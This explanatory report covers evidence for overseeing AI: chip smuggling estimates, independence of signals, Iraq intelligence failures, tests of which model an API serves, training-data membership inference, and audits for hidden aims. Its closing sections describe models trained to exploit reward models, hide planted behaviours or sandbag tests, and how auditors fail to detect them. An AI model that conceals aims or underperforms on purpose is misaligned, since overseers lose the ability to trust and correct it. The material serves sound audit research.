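The evidence on smuggling consists largely of mismatches. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips, but NVIDIA counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites. The other 50,000 may be in China, in storage, or at a site NVIDIA didn't visit.

Customs records show a similar gap. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so a Chinese importer has less reason to misreport them than a Malaysian exporter does. However, trade records often disagree for innocent reasons. For example, an importer may record where the goods originally came from, while the exporter records the first port they went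 to. Epoch AI reasonably concludes only that the gap is consistent with smuggling.

A rise in shipments is weaker evidence. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia were 366% higher in March 2025 than a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* points out that Malaysia might be building its own data centres or passing the hardware on to China. Either would produce the surge, so the likelihood ratio is probably close to 1.

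Individual cases are better evidence but cover much less. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, identified 50 shipments of restricted NVIDIA chips that reached Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, less than half a percent of the gap in the Malaysian figures. These records also don't show where the chips ended up. Many sellers in China deal in dozens of chips at a time, so even a large number of smuggled chips does not necessarily mean there is a large secret cluster.

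Comparing the chips a country has with the computing it visibly uses would help, since a large surplus might point to secret use. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total from use at between 558,000 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents, depending on how much of the hardware is busy at any time. That fivefold range is so wide that a million missing H100-equivalents would go unnoticed. The method also depends on activity that outsiders can estimate, and a secret cluster might have no public users.

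### When three signs count as one

Weak signs can still add up to a strong case if they are independent. Suppose that an overseer sees a 1% chance that an industrial site hides a cluster, and then finds three signs, each five times as likely if it does as if it doesn't. If the signs are independent, the overseer can multiply their likelihood ratios:

(1 ÷ 99) × 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 ÷ 99

The probability is now 56%. But if the three signs are three reports of the same satellite image, the ratio of 5 applies only once, so the odds are 5 to 99 and the probability is 5%.

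Copied reports can be traced to their source, but it is harder to notice when separate observations have the same innocent cause. An aluminium smelter, for example, has a heavy power line, a large substation and a hot roof. Suppose every hidden cluster has all three signs, and each sign is present at 20% of innocent sites. If the signs occur independently at innocent sites, all three will coincide at only 0.8% of them, and the combined likelihood ratio is 125. If the same 20% of sites are smelters with all three, the ratio is 5. Three different instruments then provide no more evidence than one, and the probability is again 5%. If all three signs coincide at 5% of innocent sites, the ratio is 20 and the probability is 17%. The overseer therefore needs to know how often innocent sites show all the signs together, not just how often they show each one.

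Koopmanschap and Barten describe satellite images and electricity records as independent. This is fair for missed sites, because a site that looks ordinary from above may still draw too much power. It is less true of false alarms, because a building that sheds 10 MW of heat has to draw about 10 MW of power, whatever it is used for. A harmless building that looks suspicious in an image because of its heat is therefore likely to look suspicious in electricity records too. Electricity records are a good second way to search for sites, but they add less when the overseer uses them to confirm what an image has already shown.

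The same problem affects estimates by different organisations. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that both Epoch AI and the research firm SemiAnalysis rely on satellite images, so agreement between them about a building would be weaker evidence than agreement between an image and a permit. At OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six estimates of the power per building, which ranged from 139 to 190 MW. Some came from direct reports of capacity and others from Epoch AI's cooling and chip models. These methods can go wrong in different ways, so their rough agreement is some evidence that the estimates are about right.

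Epoch AI's smuggling estimate shows how hard it can be to tell whether evidence overlaps. The Financial Times reported that smugglers had moved over $1 billion of chips into China between April and July 2025. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of chips, some of them in the same months. Epoch AI says it can't tell how many chips are in both figures, so adding the two could count some chips twice.

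Epoch AI made two estimates of the same total. Evidence of chips leaving legitimate suppliers gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents, and evidence of sales inside China gave 700,000. Epoch AI averaged random draws from each to get a combined estimate of 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The low ends of the separate ranges were 180,000 and 230,000, so averaging made the combined estimate look more certain than either one alone. That is justified only to the extent that their errors are independent, and the two estimates share a few small cases and possibly some very large ones.

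### What an empty search is worth

Finding nothing is also evidence, and its strength depends on how likely the search was to find a site. Suppose that the overseer starts with a 10% probability that a state has a hidden cluster and runs three independent searches. They would have found it with probabilities of 60%, 50% and 40%. All three come up empty. If there is a cluster, the chance of this is

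0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12

Suppose the searches are certain to find nothing if there is no cluster. The likelihood ratio is then 0.12, and the odds fall from 1:9 to 0.12:9. This lowers the probability from 10% to about 1.3%, so the three searches together removed most of the suspicion even though none of them was very good.

This result also assumes that the three methods fail independently. Suppose that 30% of the clusters a state might build would be deep underground, where all three methods fail, and that the methods do better on the rest, so that the overall detection rates are still 60%, 50% and 40%. The chance that all three miss a cluster is then about 31% instead of 12%, and the probability that a hidden cluster exists falls only to 3.4%. More searches of the same kind would barely help, because even if they found every other cluster, the probability would still be 3.2%. To lower it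 further, the overseer needs a method that can detect deep underground clusters, such as an informant.

An overseer also has to say what size of site can be ruled out by a search that finds nothing. If Clymer's program found nothing in a country, that would be good evidence against an unconcealed 50 MW site there, but almost no evidence against a 1 MW site, since the program missed every site that small in its sample.

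### Iraq's trucks

American intelligence agencies made serious mistakes about Iraq with both kinds of evidence. In November 1990 they judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal weapons programme. After the Gulf War they learned that Iraq had been much closer than almost anyone expected. They had given more weight to finding nothing than their searches justified.

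They then made the opposite mistake, concluding in October 2002 that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons and probably had a stockpile of up to 500 tons. After the invasion, investigators found no substantial stockpile and no credible sign that production had resumed. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a 2005 report to the US president, examines what went wrong.

Much of the chemical weapons case against Iraq rested on satellite images of tanker trucks. Analysts believed that the presence of "Samarra-type" trucks showed that Iraq had resumed its programme, but the commission found that they relied on this too heavily, according to its findings as reproduced by OnTheIssues. Tanker trucks can also carry water. Each new sighting may have looked like further evidence, but all of them depended on the same judgement about what the trucks were for. If that judgement was wrong, more sightings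 did not strengthen the case.

The commission also found that analysts had not realised that an apparent rise in activity at suspected sites might have come from taking more pictures. Suppose trucks visit a depot on one day in five. A satellite that photographs the depot 20 times in a year will see them about four times. If it takes 100 pictures the next year, it will see them about 20 times, a fivefold rise in sightings even though the trucks come as often as before. Analysts can correct for this by dividing the number of sightings by the number of pictures, which gives about 20% in both years.

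Counts of smuggling cases need the same correction, but search effort is much harder to measure for them. The cases Epoch AI collected add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. If all of those chips reached China and investigators catch 80% of smuggling, the true total is about 375,000. If they catch 10%, it is 3 million. Epoch AI's middle assumption is 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. An overseer who sees more cases next year will have to ask whether smuggling has grown or prosecutors have hired more staff.

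Human sources caused a separate failure. Nearly everything the agencies thought they knew about Iraq's mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The WMD Commission observed that a steady stream of reports can look like confirmation even when they all come from the same source. The 2002 estimate also included information from another informant whom officials already knew to be a fabricator, because the agencies had no common rule for recalling discredited reports. Anyone combining evidence about a hidden data centre therefore has to trace each report to the original image, document or person, and keep a record of that trail so that they can redo the calculation if a source turns out to be worthless.

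Iraq was buying high-strength aluminium tubes, and most US intelligence agencies wrongly thought they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Their reasoning was flawed because analysts concentrated on whether the tubes could work in a centrifuge and neglected how likely Iraq was to buy them for another purpose. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story.

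If analysts would have counted an admission as evidence of a weapons programme, they could not also count the denial. Probability theory doesn't allow every possible observation to increase a suspicion. In the earlier example, where the probability of a hidden cluster is 10%, a single search with a 60% detection rate and no false alarms has a 6% chance of finding one, which would raise the probability to 100%. It has a 94% chance of finding nothing, which would lower it to about 4.3%. The average of the two, weighted by how likely they are, is

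0.06 × 100% + 0.94 × 4.3% ≈ 10%

which is where the overseer started. If a discovery would raise the suspicion, an empty search has to lower it. An analyst who reads the empty search as proof of good concealment has stopped using the evidence.

Analysts can make this mistake less likely by writing down, before they order pictures of a suspicious building, what they would expect to see if it were a smelter, a cryptocurrency mine or an ordinary commercial data centre. A mine often has no backup generators because it can tolerate stopping during a power cut, so a row of generators would count against that explanation. A commercial data centre would have the same fans, generators and substation as a secret one. If that is the most likely innocent explanation, the analysts will know before they order the pictures that they need a different kind of evidence.

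## Testing a model's identity and training data from its answers

An overseer who has found a data centre still doesn't know which model is running in it, but often anyone can send that model questions. Most AI companies sell access through an API, which takes text from a customer's program and returns the model's answer, while the weights stay with the company. Outsiders have used this black-box access to test whether a service runs the model it advertises and whether a model's training data included a particular text. Testing identity is much easier, because the overseer can usually find out what an honest service's answers look like.

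A seller may substitute a smaller model because it is cheaper to run. The seller can also keep the advertised model but compress it by storing each weight with fewer digits, which saves memory and slightly changes the answers.

Asking a model to identify itself doesn't help much. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, gave three models a hidden instruction to call themselves LLaMA, a Meta model, which usually disguised them. Without the instruction, the models named their model family but rarely gave correct details such as their size.

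### Comparing a service with a trusted copy

If anyone can download the advertised model's weights, the overseer can run its own copy and compare the two. One answer from each is not enough, because models choose their words partly at random. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compared whole sets of answers. They gave 25 prompts, each a fragment of a Wikipedia article to continue, to both versions of a model and collected about ten answers per prompt from each. They then counted the positions at which two answers to the same prompt had the same token (a word or part of one). The distance between the two sets is

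average matches within the copy's answers + average matches within the service's answers − 2 × average matches between the two

Suppose that, on average, two answers from the copy match at 12 of 50 positions, two answers from the service also match at 12, and an answer from the copy matches one from the service at only 10. The distance is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 10 = 4.

To find out whether a distance of 4 is large, the overseer shuffles the labels. It pools all the answers to each prompt, splits them at random into two new sets and measures the distance again. If the service runs the same model as the copy, the labels "copy" and "service" are arbitrary, and the real distance should be similar to the shuffled ones. If only 8 of 1,000 shuffles give a distance of 4 or more, an honest service would produce a distance that large about 0.8% of the time. The overseer can therefore choose its false-alarm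 rate without a collection of past cases.

With that rate set at 5%, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked versions of five models. (A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider hides in a model's text.) The test was much weaker against the mildest compression, which stores each weight in 16 bits instead of 32.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints that sold access to Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, counting each model at each provider as one endpoint. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit version, and 11 of the 31 did. At their 1% false-alarm rate, about 0.3 false alarms would be expected among 31 endpoints. Each test cost less than a dollar. One of the three researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers disclose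 this and say that no audited provider saw the results before publication.

The test may be less sensitive than the median suggests. When Cai and colleagues tried it on smaller models compressed to eight bits, it detected fewer than 20% and usually close to 5%. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would also flag about 5% of honest services, so it barely distinguished the compressed models from honest ones.

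A provider can also cheat on only some requests. If it sends a share q of them to the cheap model, the distance shrinks to q² times its full size. At 20% substitution, the distance is 4% of its full size, and the overseer needs roughly 25 times as many answers to detect it. The provider can also learn to recognise the test prompts and send only those to the real model.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test meant to be harder for the service to recognise. The overseer asks the service each question only once, and the questions can be ordinary ones from real users. The overseer then generates many answers to the same question on the trusted copy, scores all the answers by how predictable their words are to that copy, and records where the service's answer ranks. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely,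 so the ranks should spread evenly over many questions. With the same number of requests, this test detected compression, hidden prompts, further training and replacement of the model better than the older test.

### Using the probabilities behind the words

Before a model picks each token, it calculates a probability for every token it could pick. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the answer. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found that these log probabilities reveal far more than the words do. Their test sends the letter "x", asks for one token in reply and repeats this several times. It then averages the log probability of each candidate token and uses shuffled labels to judge whether the averages have changed.

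They tried the test on 290 altered versions of five small models, some of which had received only one extra step of training. Its AUC was 0.915, compared with 0.670 for the older test by Gao and colleagues. AUC is the chance that a test gives a higher score to a randomly chosen altered model than to an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Running the new test every hour for a year would cost about 14 cents at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the older one.

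At that price, Chauvin and colleagues could watch 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months. They counted a change only if the signal rose at least 12 standard deviations above its usual level, and they found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. They had no independent way to confirm any of them. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

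This test needs log probabilities, but only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. A provider can also make the test harder at any time. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter. The monitoring also compared each service only with its own past, so a provider that had served the wrong model from the first day would have looked stable.

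### When nobody outside has a copy

Outsiders can't download GPT-5, but they can compare a reseller's answers with those from OpenAI's own API. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, did this for "shadow APIs", resellers that don't document where their access comes from and that offer models in countries where the makers don't sell them. They found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers, and tested eight models at each of three services, for a total of 24 endpoints. They used LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends a set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. For 11 of the endpoints (46%), the closest match was a different model from the one advertised.

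To measure the error rates, they built three honest services and three that substituted another model. The fingerprint falsely flagged the honest ones 3% of the time and missed the substitutions 5% of the time. For the test by Gao and colleagues, the figures were 4.67% and 18.67%. A pass on that test therefore has a likelihood ratio for substitution of 18.67 ÷ 95.33, or about 0.2. An overseer who gave substitution a 50% chance before the test would give it a 16% chance after a pass.

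These error rates are probably too low, because the three substitutions copied patterns that the fingerprint had already found in the market. Sports researchers similarly tested a new method on athletes whom the old one had caught. The rates provide little evidence about subtler substitutions that both tests would miss.

Some of the 11 mismatches are also odd. In four, the closest match was a larger or newer model from the same family, such as GPT-5 when the customer had ordered GPT-5-mini. A dishonest seller would have little reason to make that substitution. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics competition. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can score close to the advertised model on standard tests. It seems more likely that the tool, which can only pick from its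 list of known models, picked the wrong one. The answers probably did differ from GPT-5's, since the equality test also found a difference, but that doesn't establish what the customer got instead.

A fingerprint can also mislead when it identifies the model correctly. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model, but their accuracy on medical exam questions averaged about 37%, against 84% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues guess that the resellers had turned off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money. Each reseller gave the same answer as Google on 49.57% to 49.65% of the questions. Such similar figures suggest that the resellers shared a supplier, so the three failures may not be independent, but performance alone can't show the cause.

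A newer method, *KBF* (2026), uses questions at the edge of what a model knows. It detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a seller money and flagged none of 16 honest controls. With so few controls, the result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as 17%.

### Different does not mean fraudulent

All of these tests compare outputs, so a positive result means only that the outputs differ by more than chance would explain. The difference may come from a cheaper model or from a different setting. In the Perplexity samples that Gao and colleagues published, three continuations of the same sentence all began with the same publisher and year, while the reference model's continuations varied. One would expect this if the service ran the right model with less randomness than the customer had requested.

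Hardware and software can also affect the test results. The same model returns slightly different probabilities depending on which other requests the chip is processing, and a provider may spread requests over different kinds of chips. One of the 37 changes that Chauvin and colleagues found was probably a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. The labels on the tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same.

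A hidden prompt can change a model's answers a great deal without changing its weights. Chauvin and colleagues note that Grok ran on the social network X with an altered hidden prompt three times in 2025. Its maker, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of the changes and a bad update for the third. A test would have been right to flag these changes, but customers were still getting Grok.

A flag is therefore strong evidence of a difference but weak evidence of fraud, because undeclared compression or a software update would trigger it just as readily. The overseer has to compare the finding with what the seller promised. In 2024, Gao and colleagues found that only two of the nine providers disclosed changes that could affect their outputs, which left customers with little to compare against. Chauvin and colleagues argue that providers should disclose any systematic change, whatever its cause.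 A contract with that term would make the overseer's job much easier, because an undisclosed difference would be a breach regardless of motive.

Passing an identity test doesn't guarantee that later answers come from the same model, because the provider can switch models the next day. Proving which model gave a particular answer requires the provider's cooperation, through cryptography or special hardware.

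### Was this text in the training data?

Training a language model raises the probability it gives to each next word of the training texts, so a text should get a higher probability if the model was trained on it. A test based on this effect is called membership inference. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) introduced the method in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, using black-box access to models that classify data. One of their datasets covered hospital discharges, where just knowing that someone is in the data reveals something private.

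A high probability alone is weak evidence that a model was trained on a text, because almost any model gives a high probability to, for example, a nursery rhyme. The overseer also needs to know what probability a similar model would give the text if it had not been trained on it. Shokri and colleagues estimated this by training imitation models with and without the record in question.

Training comparison models for a large language model takes a great deal of computation. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, did it for models of up to a billion parameters, training their comparison models on more than 20 billion tokens. The AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings, so even at this scale the test would rank an unused text above a used one more than 30% of the time. Larger commercial models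 are probably even harder to test. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the signal from a single text fades as models grow and train on more data in fewer passes.

Researchers have responded by pooling many texts, such as everything a newspaper has published. Suppose training texts score 0.1 standard deviations higher on average than unused ones. That difference is too small to detect in one article, but averaging 10,000 articles shrinks the random noise to 0.01 standard deviations, a tenth of the difference. But pooling also makes any other difference easier to detect. If the newspaper's plain style makes its articles 0.1 standard deviations more predictable than the comparison texts, the result looks the same even if the model trained on none of the articles.

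### The missing comparison group

To state a false-alarm rate, an overseer needs texts that resemble the disputed one but were certainly not in the model's training data. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that such texts are almost impossible to find for a commercial model.

Texts published after the developer finished collecting data can serve as examples that the model was not trained on, but they also mention newer events. A model may give a low probability to a 2023 article about a balloon over North America because its training data did not cover the story, and a higher probability to a 2016 article because other pages in the data covered the same events. The test would then separate old articles from new ones, even if the developer had used neither article.

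An overseer can narrow the gap by comparing texts from the month before the cutoff with texts from the month after, but the test then covers only one month of publications. It may also miss real use, because a developer whose data ends in February might have last copied the website in question a year earlier. Cutoff dates are not always accurate either. OpenAI has acknowledged that some of its training data may be later than the official date.

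Unpublished drafts are another candidate for comparison, since they have the same author, subject and date, but the final version is usually more polished, which can raise its score. Publishing a text also affects what others write later. Zhang, Das and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and might equally have written about Leo Osborne. If a developer removed every line of the Harry Potter books from its data, the model would still assign "Harry Potter" a far higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because the name appears so often in reviews, fan pages and Wikipedia. For the same reason, a model's ability to summarise a book doesn't show that the developer trained it on the book, though some authors have used this ability as evidence in a lawsuit against OpenAI.

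Even a perfect set of comparison texts can give a misleading false-alarm rate for a particular article. If a developer retrained a model many times without that article, and half of the retrained models still gave it a high probability, the false-alarm rate for that article would be 50%. An overseer with only the one existing model could test it on a thousand other unused articles, flag none of them and report a rate close to zero. The average rate is a poor guide to an unusual article, just as it is to an athlete with a rare blood disorder, and unusual cases are the ones a test picks out.

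In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that tests for whether a record was in a model's training data often flag texts or images that merely resemble that data. They describe a hypothetical court case in which an auditor accuses a company of using a particular record, and the defence lawyer presents many similar records that the test also flags but the company never used.

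Membership inference still works in a laboratory, where researchers control the training data and can retrain the model. Elsewhere, a high score could be a reason to ask the developer for its records. But the overseer can't say how often the test would implicate an innocent developer, and would need to know that before making a serious accusation.

### Planting a marker in advance

A publisher can create the missing comparison group before releasing an article. It generates a list of random strings, picks one at random and hides it in the article, perhaps in part of the web page's code that browsers don't display. The remaining strings are the comparison group. They were generated the same way as the hidden string, but no developer could have trained on them because the publisher never released them.

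Suppose the list has 1,000 strings. When a new model comes out, the publisher obtains the model's probability for each of them and finds that the planted one ranks first. If the model was not trained on the planted string, each of the 1,000 was equally likely to come first, so chance explains the result once in 1,000. More generally, if the publisher accepts any of the top k places out of N,

false-alarm rate ≤ k ÷ N

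This holds for any model, even if the publisher knows nothing about how the developer trained it. Say the publisher initially sees a 10% chance that the model was trained on its marker, and markers like this one come first in only 20% of the models trained on them. If the marker comes first, the likelihood ratio is 0.2 ÷ 0.001 = 200, and the probability rises to about 96%. If it doesn't, the probability falls only to about 8%.

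To keep this guarantee, the publisher has to deposit the list with a third party before publication. Otherwise, a developer could say that the publisher invented the losing strings afterwards. The publisher should also count its attempts, because if it tests 50 innocent models, there is about a 5% chance that the marker ranks first in at least one. The marker has to be meaningless, so that it doesn't influence what other people write. Someone may still copy the whole page, including the hidden marker, and then the test shows only that the developer trained on a copy, not where the developer got that copy.

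Detection is harder to guarantee. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) planted sequences in the training data of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens. Short and medium-length sequences did not help detection even when repeated 100 times, although the study concludes that traps can work in a real model. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (2024) found that markers become harder to detect as the training set grows, but that detection stays strong if the model grows too. It also confirmed that the method is feasible on a 176-billion-parameter model.

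Repetition also makes a marker easy to remove. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that planted sequences are vulnerable to deduplication, in which a developer deletes repeated passages from its training data. Developers have ordinary reasons to do this, so a missing marker is not evidence of a cover-up.

*Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes markers that would survive paraphrasing of the whole document, and claims an AUC above 0.86 in that case. It bases the strength of its markers on earlier literature, so the figure needs independent testing on real models. The markers survive paraphrase because they steer the text towards particular topics. Unlike a random string, a topic can spread to other people's pages, so the false-alarm rate becomes less certain as markers get better at surviving rewriting.

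The publisher also needs more access than most services give. An API that returns only text, or the 20 most likely next tokens, doesn't reveal the probability of an arbitrary string. Researchers found a way to reconstruct the full set of probabilities using a setting that adjusts how likely each token is. According to Cai and colleagues, several major providers then removed or restricted that setting.

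### Verbatim reproduction

Markers don't work for text that is already public. The best evidence that a model was trained on such text is that it reproduces a long passage word for word from a short prompt. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, the New York Times reported that ChatGPT, given the opening of an article about Russian bounties in Afghanistan, continued it exactly as printed.

Zhang, Das and colleagues explain why this is convincing even without a comparison group. If all plausible continuations were about equally likely, then

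false-alarm rate ≲ number of prompts tried ÷ number of plausible continuations

Suppose a passage is 50 words long and the writer had just two reasonable choices for each word. That gives 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible passages. Even someone who tried a million prompts would have only about a one in a billion chance of getting the exact passage by luck.

Real continuations are not equally likely, so the formula is only a guide. A model that continues "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" gives no evidence about its training data, and neither does one that repeats a passage from the prompt. To count as evidence, the reproduced passage has to be long and hard to guess, and the prompt has to be short. Famous passages are also quoted all over the web, so reproducing one shows that the model was trained on those words, but not necessarily on the book itself.

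A failed attempt at extraction is much weaker evidence, and gives an author very little information about whether the developer used their book. The model may have trained on the book without memorising it closely enough to repeat it, or the developer may have added a filter that blocks long quotations.

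## Looking for a model's hidden aims with and without its internals

Looking for a hidden aim is harder than checking whether a developer trained a model on a certain book, because the overseer has the book but doesn't know in advance what the aim is. Training might leave a model with a bias towards one country's interests, or a habit of doing whatever its graders reward, and the model may deny this when asked. No one can yet reliably read a model's aims from its weights.

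Researchers can test oversight of AI models by creating the violation themselves, an experiment nobody could run with a uranium programme. They train a model to have a secret behaviour, give the model to auditors who don't know what the behaviour is, and count how often the auditors find it with different kinds of access.

### The dispute over access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distinguish several levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to each word. White-box access lets the auditor see the weights and activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes a text) and train the model further. "Outside-the-box" access covers people and information connected with the model, including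 its training data, its documentation and the results of the developer's own tests.

One argument against relying on black-box access is that an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so a model that misbehaves only after a rare phrase will probably pass. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. If a filter blocks bad outputs, the auditor can't tell how the model would behave without it. With white-box access, an auditor can search for failures more efficiently, and can train the model a little to see whether abilities appear that prompting missed. Casper and colleagues add that auditors could run these analyses through an interface that doesn't let them copy the weights, which would address much of the worry about theft.

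Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that black-box access is the minimum an auditor needs. Their best point, about attribution, is that an answer is something the system actually did, whereas an odd activation pattern or a worrying line of training code might never affect what users see. A black-box test also works on any model, exposes no trade secrets and is cheap enough to repeat whenever the developer changes something.

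The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, and mostly about how much extra access is worth. Cen and Alur accept that black-box audits have blind spots and sometimes need more access, and Casper and colleagues don't want auditors to stop asking the model questions. The quality of that access also matters. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated fairness audits and found that anonymising the data or cutting it down could greatly increase the auditor's errors.

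### The model trained to please its graders

In March 2025, Anthropic described a blind audit of a model with a planted objective. AI developers often train a model using a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. Anthropic trained a version of its Claude model to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the model's training. The model first learned from documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and some were dangerous, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of them and conceal that it was doing so.

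Three of the four human teams that investigated the model found the objective. Later work suggests that access to the training data mattered more than the tools that read the model's internals. When Anthropic repeated the audit with AI agents, one of their tools was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that often have a recognisable meaning. The agents could succeed only if researchers had fitted the tool to data that included the fake Oxford documents. The tool may therefore have worked largely as a complicated way of searching for incriminating documents. There might be no such documents for an aim that arose by accident.

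Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic tried to read the objective from the activations without that help. Their tool, a natural language autoencoder (NLA), uses two copies of the model. The first turns an activation into a short text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, so the text has to carry information about the activation. But the text doesn't have to be true, and it sometimes describes details that were not in the prompt.

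According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with this tool but no training data found the model's underlying motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools. Agents with the tool therefore still failed at least 85% of the time. Anthropic built the tool, ran the test and wrote the marking scheme. It also added a clause to the scheme giving credit for evidence from internals, after deciding that the old scheme undervalued such evidence. The tool mainly helped agents see what the model's odd habits had in common, and didn't help them find many more of those habits.

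The best evidence about this model's aims was outside the model. When agents could search the text that contained the fake study, they often found the study almost immediately, and the NLA did not help them.

### Comparing tools on many models

Testing on one planted objective can't show which tools work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in models, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They built four models for each behaviour, 56 in all, by combining two methods of planting it with two methods of training the model not to admit to it.

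An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Tools given to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many samples of the model writing the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
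| Chat, plus changes to the activations meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

The two best tools in the table are black-box. They may work because the training taught each model to hide its behaviour when answering as an assistant, but not necessarily when writing something else. Agents using the second tool found the favouritism towards Anthropic in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on some models, because the model kept generating fictional users who said they worked there. None of the white-box tools helped agents find it.

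White-box tools raised agents' average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the more effective training against disclosure. Agents with these tools could still do everything the chat-only agents could, so the extra access made them worse. For example, models altered in an attempt to make them honest often admitted to faults they didn't have, and agents wasted time on false leads.

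These results count against the idea that seeing a model's internals will by itself produce a better audit. Casper and colleagues' idea of white-box access also includes training the model further, which Sheshadri and colleagues did not test, so the results don't refute them. A better investigator might also get more out of the internals. The agent was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and didn't always use the tools it had. In two-thirds of the runs where it could ask the model to continue a text but had to write each text itself, it never asked.

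That explanation applies less to the hardest models, where average success was 22.2% and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

### Adding innocent models

Every model in *AuditBench* has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark measures a detection rate but no false-alarm rate. An agent that always makes ten guesses would report ten behaviours even in a model with none planted.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test and could make a dangerous model look safe. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared two models that sandbagged and three innocent ones designed to look suspicious. A blue team then had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers by questioning the models, reading their answers and examining their activations.

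The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. It caught one of the two sandbaggers and accused all three innocent models, for a detection rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 100%. At those rates, an accusation would be evidence of innocence. Five models are far too few to support that conclusion, but the result shows how badly a skilled team can do when someone is trying to mislead it.

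In a second round the blue team could also train the models, and it got two out of five right, where guessing at random would average two and a half. Training was still useful, because a single correct example of a test question brought out the full ability of both sandbaggers. It sometimes improved innocent models too, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. But an overseer who needs to know what a model can do may not have to determine whether it was hiding its ability. The training result is the best experimental support so far for giving auditors more than black-box access.

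### From planted behaviours to unplanned ones

Auditors want to find aims that nobody planted. How much the experiments reveal about such aims depends on how closely a planted behaviour resembles a natural one.

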